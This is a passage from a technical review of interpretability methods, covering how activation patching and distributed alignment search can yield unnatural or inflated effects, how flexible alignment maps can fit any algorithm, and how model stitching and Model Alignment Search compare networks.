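The patched activation (1, 1) in the two-unit example never occurs for any picture, because unit 2 is always 0. Grant and colleagues show that interventions often produce activations that do not occur naturally. Suppose the activations for one class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin and so lies outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that exhaustive patching of coordinates will eventually produce a point outside almost any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

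Interventions can produce activations unlike those the network produces naturally. This happened in tests of three common methods: adding the difference between two class averages, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and a version of distributed alignment search (DAS). In each case, the altered activations differed more from natural ones than two samples of natural activations differed from each other.

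Such a state is harmless to claims about the output if the unnatural part lies in the behavioural null space. It can also be harmless if a later step uses only part of the information in a unit. For example, suppose a layer uses only the sign of unit *b*, and *b* is usually large when another unit, *a*, is large. Patching a small positive *b* into a run with a large *a* creates a combination that never occurs, but *b* is still positive, so the output stays the same. The patch would still be a problem for a claim about an intermediate step that depends on *b*'s size.

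Other unnatural states activate pathways that are silent on every natural input, such as the dormant ReLU in the small network that Grant and colleagues construct. That network has three ReLUs and assigns an input to class A if their outputs add up to more than zero. Two activations belong to class A and two to class B:

A: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0)

B: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1)

The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which changes the network's answer to A. The three ReLUs now output 0, 0 and 0.5, so the answer comes entirely from the third one, which outputs 0 for all four natural activations. The intervention therefore only looks like a successful test of the direction that separates the classes.

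Recording which units become active only after an intervention would detect this. Grant and colleagues also suggest moving the altered activation to the nearest point among the mixtures of natural A activations. Here that point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the network no longer answers A. But the network never naturally produces this point either, as it is the average of the two A activations, so an intervention can fail this second control without having used a hidden pathway.

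An unnatural state may also appear harmless until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, an added context input can produce a third answer, C. After the same intervention, the network still answers A when the context value is below 0.75, but answers C when it is higher. Without the intervention, no context value below 1 would produce C. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing interventions in several contexts and reporting how far the altered activations differ from natural ones.

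They also tried to prevent the problem by adding a penalty to DAS training. The penalty pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations that have the variable values the patch is meant to produce. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing the share of successful swaps. In a small synthetic task, subspaces trained with this penalty alone transferred better to new classes than those from ordinary DAS. The penalty reduces the risk, but an activation close to natural ones can still trigger a hidden pathway.

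### Parts with a larger effect than the whole

A learned direction often changes the output more than the complete activation that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain when this happens. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let *w* be the gradient of the output, which gives the change in output per small change in each unit. Patching along a direction *d* of length one adds (*d*ᵀΔ)*d* to the base activation, so to first order, meaning that curvature is ignored,

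effect of *d* ≈ (*w*ᵀ*d*)(*d*ᵀΔ)

If a set of orthogonal directions spans the whole layer, patching along each one adds a component of Δ, and these components sum to Δ. Their effects therefore sum to *w*ᵀΔ, the effect of whole-state patching. One component can have a larger effect than the whole only if the others have a combined effect in the opposite direction. In the cat-and-dog table, the two diagonal directions have effects of 1 and −1, so whole-state patching has an effect of 0.

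For one pair of inputs, the largest effect of any single direction is

½(*w*ᵀΔ + ‖*w*‖‖Δ‖)

The direction with the largest effect lies halfway between *w* and Δ, and its effect exceeds that of the whole activation unless *w* and Δ point the same way. For example, if Δ = (1, 0) and *w* = (1, 1), the network uses the first unit, and both that unit and the whole activation have an effect of 1. The halfway direction has an effect of 1.207, and the direction at right angles to it has an effect of −0.207. A larger effect therefore does not mean that a direction isolates the concept better.

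DAS tends to find such directions because its usual training loss, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the source's answer becomes more probable. The loss therefore rewards a larger effect even after the direction's effect has matched that of the whole activation.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in fourteen language models on 90 tasks. They began with the last activation before the output, where whole-state patching produces exactly the total effect of changing the prompt. DAS produced a larger effect than this in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The median DAS effect for each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total effect. When they changed only the loss, to penalise any departure from the total effect, the DAS effect differed from it by a median of 3.0 per cent.

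The excess is predictable before training. If every pair of prompts shares one readout direction, at an angle θ to the average change in activation, the largest effect of intervening on a single direction is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of intervening on the whole activation. On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7°, which gives a factor of about 3.3.

The researchers compared DAS with whole-state patching at 18,221 locations (combinations of layer and position) in six small models. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the total effect.

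Much of the excess inside the network comes from attention. A patched activation can make the final token position attend more to the patched position, even when the natural change in activation would not. Holding all later attention weights at their original values removed 58 per cent of the total excess but only 10 per cent of the effect of whole-state patching.

A second feature that opposes the first might also explain an excess, since it would reduce the effect of the whole activation. Some tasks compared sentences whose subjects differed in both number and noun, such as "senators" and "minister". When the researchers built new pairs that differed only in number, the excess remained about the same.

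### A check on the size of a learned effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for anyone who reports a learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same location. Because a location may matter only in combination with another, also measure what it adds when patched together with one other part of the sentence, and use the larger effect.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective.
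3. If the reference is not clearly above zero, do not treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the location.

They also advise repeating the patch with attention held fixed. The table shows the results of this check on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had to judge a film review containing the words "sweet" and "cherished". It gives each effect as a multiple of the total effect.

| Location | DAS | Whole-state patching | Ratio | Share of the DAS effect removed by fixing attention |
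|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89% |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | About 0 | None | 88% |
| Last activation before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |

The verb "cherished" at layer 10 would seem more important than the adjective "sweet" at layer 8 from the DAS results alone, but whole-state patching gives the opposite order.

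On the *CausalGym* benchmark, DAS scored a median of two to three times as much as whole-state patching and beat every other method. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the benchmark's measurements in six models and found that this lead came from effects beyond those of the complete activation. The lead therefore does not show that DAS finds better locations.

The check suits experiments in which the patched model should give the source's own answer, not those that change only one of several variables at a location. It also tests only the size of an effect, not what the direction represents. Makelov and colleagues' residual-stream direction would fail because its effect is larger than that of the complete activation (140.7 against 123.6 per cent), although other tests support it. The disputed direction in their toy network would pass, since it has exactly the same effect as the complete activation.

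### A "truth" subspace that held the model's answer

A subspace can also have an effect while representing something other than the concept it is labelled with. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* (ICML 2026) applied DAS to three language models judging whether sums were correct. DAS found an "arithmetic truth" subspace that could correct wrong judgements.

The researchers then trained two probes and tested them on new examples. The probe for whether the sum was correct performed at chance, while the probe for the model's judgement was perfectly accurate. They concluded that the subspace encoded a bias towards one answer rather than whether the sum was correct.

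Suppose a model wrongly calls 2 + 3 = 5 false, and researchers replace its activation in one subspace with the activation from another sum, the source, which the model calls true. This will correct the mistake if the subspace represents whether the source sum is correct, but also if it represents only the model's answer, "true". The two explanations predict the same result as long as the model judges the source sums correctly.

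The control is to use examples where the truth and the model's judgement differ. The new examples must have included many of these, because if the model had usually been right on them, a subspace that perfectly revealed its judgement would also have revealed the truth more often than chance. Patching can provide a similar test. If the source is a correct sum that the model calls false, patching a subspace that encodes the truth should push the answer towards "true", while patching one that encodes the model's judgement should push it towards "false".

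The models made better judgements when they reasoned in writing before answering, and the researchers report that this worked by bypassing the subspace. A subspace that controls the answer under one kind of prompt may therefore matter less under another.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS looks for a variable along linear directions, but a network may store it in a nonlinear form. Some researchers therefore replace the rotation in DAS with a more flexible reversible function, called an alignment map. The map converts an activation into a new list of variables. The researchers swap some of these variables, then apply the map's inverse to get an activation back.

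Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task if the map between them is unrestricted. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output. The map can then act as a look-up table. It identifies the input from its activation, assigns the intermediate value the algorithm would have computed, and after a swap selects an activation that leads to the algorithm's answer. A perfect score with such a map is therefore no evidence of how the network solves the task, because the map itself can carry out the algorithm.

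Sutter and colleagues found that ordinary training can come close to this result. On the equality task from the original DAS study, rotations again worked poorly in the third layer, but flexible maps scored almost perfectly in every layer. The flexible maps also produced over 80 per cent of the predicted swaps in a network with random weights.

The results were more extreme in Pythia language models given sentences like the one about Mary and John. The hypothesis was that a model works out the order of the names and then uses it to choose one. Models with 31 and 70 million parameters cannot do the task, yet flexible maps could align them with this algorithm. The alignment was perfect for untrained models of every size tested. In a model with 410 million parameters, a rotation came close to a perfect score only after full training, when the model had learned the task.

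These scores came from examples not used in training, so a held-out test did not expose the problem. A better control is to train the same kind of map on a network with random weights. Any success there comes from the map and the network's architecture, because the network has not learned the task. Reporting scores for maps of increasing complexity also shows how much the result depends on the map's flexibility.

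One algorithm, in which the network stores only the identity of the first object, was hard to fit in practice. Accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent, or chance, with every map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small. They also note that the theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs.

Limiting the map to rotations avoids the look-up table but can miss information stored nonlinearly, and researchers have no agreed way to decide how flexible the map should be. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) keeps the map linear and reports only how far a learned subspace outperforms random subspaces and a patch that needs no learned mechanism. It also tests whether subspaces trained on one type of example work on others. A map that merely fits its training examples would probably fail this test. The comparison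 with whole-state patching is still necessary with a linear map, because the inflated effects that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured came from single directions.

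## Comparing two networks by exchanging their activations

Researchers compute a CKA score from recorded activations alone, so it cannot show whether one network could do its task with another network's activations. They can test this directly by feeding one network's activations into the other and measuring how well the combined network performs.

### Model stitching

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced this technique, known as model stitching, in 2015. They found that some early layers of a network trained to recognise places were compatible with the image classifier AlexNet. Two groups took it up again independently in 2021: Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, and Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*. The procedure has five steps:

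1. Take two trained networks, a sender and a receiver, and freeze their weights.
2. Cut both at a chosen layer. Keep the sender's layers up to the cut and the receiver's layers after it.
3. Join the two halves with a simple map *s*, usually linear with a constant added.
4. Train only *s*, so that the stitched network performs the receiver's task.
5. Test the stitched network on new inputs and calculate

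stitching penalty = error of the stitched network − error of the receiver alone

Stitching has an advantage over alignment scores because it takes the receiver's later weights into account. Networks X and Y from the section on CCA show this. X carries *a* and *b*, Y carries *a* and *c*, and their linear CKA is 0.9999 regardless of what they output. When Y is the receiver and outputs *a*, a map can supply *a* from X's activations and the penalty is zero, but if Y outputs *c*, no map can recover it from those activations and the stitched network fails.

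The result of stitching does not depend on the sender's later weights. If X outputs *b* and Y outputs *a*, stitching X into Y works perfectly, even though X does not use *a*. The receiver's frozen layers act as an elaborate probe on the sender, so success does not show whether the sender uses the information.

Stitching can often join networks whose layers have low CKA. Bansal and colleagues compared an image classifier trained with labels to one that had learned its features without labels. CKA between their layers ranged from 0.35 to 0.9, but the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 percentage points. Csiszárik and colleagues stitched a network to itself and trained the map to lower CKA while preserving the outputs. CKA fell below 0.7 with almost no change in accuracy. By comparison, CKA averaged 0.92 for successful stitches between separately trained networks of that type.

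*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) uses kernel alignment, the family of scores that includes CKA, to derive an upper bound on the error after stitching. This bound is consistent with the experiments because it still allows networks with low alignment to stitch well.

Csiszárik and colleagues also limited the map to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions. Maps trained on the task outperformed maps that kept the directions with the highest variance. This is further evidence against treating variance as a measure of importance, as SVCCA does.

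### What the map can learn

A flexible enough map could perform the task itself. Bansal and colleagues therefore kept the map simple and, as a control, also stitched in an untrained sender. This gave a high penalty, especially at later layers, which shows that the map cannot perform the task on its own. However, a successful stitch may still not mean that the two layers are alike.

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) joined every ordered pair of 16 small image classifiers at many combinations of layers. Late layers of the sender worked well with much earlier layers of the receiver, although they had expected each layer to fit only a few similar layers in the other network. Possibly a late layer still holds everything the receiver needs to identify the class, or the map produces unnatural activations that happen to give the right answer. They measured how far the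 mapped activations were from the receiver's usual ones, but the differences were too small and inconsistent to settle the question.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found stronger evidence for unnatural activations. They compared the usual method with direct matching, which ignores the task and chooses *s* to minimise

average of ‖*s*(sender's activation) − receiver's activation‖

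over the same inputs. They then tested how often each method rated a layer as most similar to itself, and how often it picked out the corresponding layer in a separately trained copy. The table gives the percentage of correct matches for a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer (ViT).

| Method | Itself, ResNet | Itself, ViT | Counterpart, ResNet | Counterpart, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching, trained on the task | 63.75 | 24.17 | 35.28 | 10.00 |
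| Stitching, direct matching | 100 | 100 | 66.39 | 11.85 |
| Linear CKA | 100 | 100 | 96.11 | 34.81 |
| PWCCA | 100 | 100 | 12.50 | 8.33 |

When stitching was trained on the task, a different layer often scored as more similar to a given layer than that layer did to itself. Near-ties may partly explain this failure, since many distant layers stitched with excellent accuracy and small differences would then decide the ranking. But Balogh and Jelasity also trained detectors to distinguish a layer's normal activations from unusual ones, and in most cases these detectors almost completely separated the mapped activations from the receiving network's own. The maps had started from direct matching, so training on the task had moved their outputs away from natural activations.

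Direct matching avoids most of this problem but can miss a connection that works. In experiments by Csiszárik and colleagues, it caused accuracy to collapse at several layers where training the connection on the task succeeded.

### Networks that rely on different cues

Two networks can also stitch well when they classify images by different features. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) coloured the backgrounds of MNIST digits. They trained a receiver on images where only the digit's shape predicted the label, and a sender on images where only the background colour did. They then trained the map on images where both shape and colour predicted the label. The stitched network was more accurate than the receiver alone at every layer tested.

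Information about shape could still have passed through the sender, even though the sender had not learned to use it. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues used a sender trained on plain patches of colour and a receiver trained on greyscale digits, and they trained and tested the map between them on colour patches. The receiver was 99.0 per cent accurate on digits, and the stitched network was 100 per cent accurate on colours.

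They also replaced the sender with random numbers. For each class they drew one random vector and added noise to it to make thousands of examples. When they fed these into a network trained on ImageNet, accuracy was below 5 per cent at the two earliest cuts, 96.59 per cent at the third and 100 per cent at later cuts. The network's accuracy on ImageNet photographs was 76.13 per cent.

Smith and colleagues suggest that stitching works in these cases mainly because the sender's activations form well-separated clusters, one per class. The map only has to send each cluster to a region that the receiver assigns to the right class. Stitching accuracy fell when they added more noise to the clusters. They also succeeded in stitching a digit classifier to itself with every label shifted by one, so that the receiver classified the sender's 7s as 8s. An untrained sender lacks such clusters, so Bansal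 and colleagues' control would not reveal the problem.

The experiments with plain colours, noise and shifted labels depart from normal stitching, because the map is trained on a new task instead of the receiver's own. The first experiment follows the normal procedure but allows shape information to leak through. Neither kind is conclusive alone, but together they make it hard to infer from a successful stitch that two networks rely on the same features.

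Smith and colleagues' results also weaken a claim that one network's activations are better than another's. Bansal and colleagues found that early layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000, and they took such gains as a sign of better representations. But Smith and colleagues found that stitching the colour network into the digit network raised accuracy, and so did the reverse at some layers, so by the same reasoning each network's representations would be better than the other's.

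A failed stitch is also ambiguous, since training may simply not have found a map that would have worked.

### Testing what the sender treats as the same

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, try to detect differences in cues by changing the images used to train the map. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the sender's activation at the cut nearly matches its activation for the original, though the two images may look nothing alike. They then train the map on the generated images, with the receiver's own response to each one as the target.

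Suppose the sender recognises cats by a coloured pixel in the picture and the receiver recognises them by shape. A generated image may contain the coloured pixel but no cat. The sender's activation is then the same as for a real cat picture, but the receiver's response is different, so the map learns the wrong connection and fails on real pictures. If both networks ignored the same differences between images, the map would still work. The training target has to come from the receiver, because training on the label "cat" would hide the disagreement between the networks.

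Athanasiadis and colleagues measured success by comparing the class probabilities of the stitched network, *h*, with those of the receiver, *g*:

agreement = *g*·*h* / max(*g*·*g*, *h*·*h*)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. They stitched several senders into one CIFAR-10 classifier. One sender had learned from pictures with class-specific coloured pixels and was barely better than chance without them. Ordinary stitching gave high agreement at deep layers even for this sender, whereas with the new method agreement soon fell to chance. The new method also greatly reduced the map's use of pixel cues that neither network had encountered in training.

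Similarly, it revealed differences between ordinary classifiers and classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause mistakes. Ordinary stitching had made the two kinds look similar.

Athanasiadis and colleagues also calculated CKA on normal test images and on generated ones. As with stitching, the generated images revealed differences that the normal ones had not. But CKA and stitching could still give considerably different scores on the generated images, which the researchers take as evidence that stitching adds information beyond CKA. It may, but they acknowledge that there is no independent measure of functional similarity, so the difference does not show which score is right.

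The generated images are a weakness because they start as noise, and two networks could respond differently to them while using the same features in real photographs. The method also failed the basic check of matching a network to itself in one setting, which used a large vision transformer trained to match the receiver's output probabilities.

### Model Alignment Search

Stitching replaces the receiver's complete activation. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, combines it with distributed alignment search (DAS) to exchange only a subspace. Model Alignment Search (MAS) trains a rotation for each network, together with a scaling factor, so that the first few coordinates after rotation hold the information to be shared. If *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ are the scaled rotations, *h*₁ is the source activation in network 1 and *h*₂ the base activation in network 2, the swap replaces *h*₂ with

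*Q*₂⁻¹[(*I* − *D*)*Q*₂*h*₂ + *DQ*₁*h*₁]

for layers of equal width. *D* keeps the shared coordinates and sets the rest to zero, and *I* − *D* does the reverse.

For example, suppose both networks count objects. Network 1 stores the count in its first unit, and network 2 stores half the count in its second unit. *Q*₁ can leave the units as they are, while *Q*₂ exchanges the two units and doubles them. If network 1 has counted three objects and network 2 has the activation (0.4, 2.5), which represents a count of five, replacing network 2's count with network 1's gives (0.4, 1.5) and leaves the first unit unchanged. Network 2 should then continue as if it had counted three.

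Training includes swapping activations between the networks in both directions and between two inputs within each network. The within-network swaps encourage the rotation to separate what affects behaviour from what does not. Grant scores the result by how often behaviour after a new swap matches the prediction, and reports the score for the worse direction.

Most of the experiments use small networks that read a sequence of object tokens and must then produce the same number of response tokens. The networks were more than 99.99 per cent accurate for counts from 1 to 20. Some were gated recurrent units (GRUs), which carry an activation of 128 numbers from each token to the next, and others were two-layer transformers.

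Swapping activations between GRUs trained from different starting weights transferred behaviour successfully at both the input and hidden layers, but RSA gave a much lower score at the input layer. This is only weak evidence against RSA in general, because the input-layer score returned to near its maximum when Grant compared the distance tables with an ordinary correlation instead of a rank correlation.

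The hidden layers of GRUs and transformers appeared considerably similar under CKA and RSA, but MAS transferred behaviour poorly between them. Earlier work found that these transformers recompute the count from the previous tokens at every step, whereas a GRU carries it forward. Changing the count at one position therefore changes what a GRU does next but has little lasting effect on a transformer.

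MAS needed about 4 dimensions to transfer the GRUs' behaviour, while stitching was almost perfect with a map of 2. Stitching needs fewer because it overwrites the whole activation, so the map has to produce only one workable activation for each behaviour. The map can also use activity that has no effect in the sender. In MAS, the swapped part has to work alongside the rest of the base activation. MAS also needs only one matrix per network, so comparing ten networks would take 10 matrices, while stitching in every direction would take 90. But Grant tested only two networks at a time, and notes that training more together could make the alignments worse.

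Researchers can also use MAS to compare how networks encode a single variable. GRUs were trained to count, to round the count to a multiple of three, or to give its remainder after division by four. DAS could find a number variable in each of them. Swapping this variable between networks trained on different tasks worked less well than one would expect from the DAS results if the networks encoded numbers in the same way.

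In a test on language models with 1.5 billion parameters, exchanging activations worked better between two models fine-tuned on toxic text than between one of them and a model fine-tuned on non-toxic text. For the non-toxic models, results did not differ significantly by whether the other model was toxic or non-toxic, so the test is far from a reliable way to detect toxicity.

Like DAS, MAS is trained on the same kind of outcome used to evaluate it, and Grant acknowledges that the method cannot guarantee that a swap excludes irrelevant activity. Swapping only a few dimensions reduces this risk but does not remove it, as the example of a single direction in GPT-2's MLP showed.

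### When one system is a brain

An experimenter who has only recordings from a brain can feed them into an artificial network but cannot put the network's activations into the brain. Sexton and Love (2022) transformed brain recordings and fed them into a trained vision model. As with stitching, success with this method does not show that the brain uses the information.

Grant simulated the problem by treating one GRU as if it could only be recorded. Training on the remaining swaps did not work well for swaps into the restricted GRU, so Grant added another training target. If a swap should leave the restricted GRU with a count of three, the method finds an activation recorded from that GRU at a count of three and moves the swapped activation towards it. Among the compared methods that had not trained on the restricted GRU's behaviour, this gave the best transfer into that GRU, and it did not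 reduce transfer in the other direction.

Grant could check this result because the restricted network was actually a GRU. For a brain, the extra target can only make the predicted activity resemble recorded activity. Testing whether the predicted activity would change behaviour still requires stimulation, for example by optogenetics, which controls neurons with light. Grant suggests training the alignment on recordings first and stimulating only to test it, which could reduce the stimulation needed.
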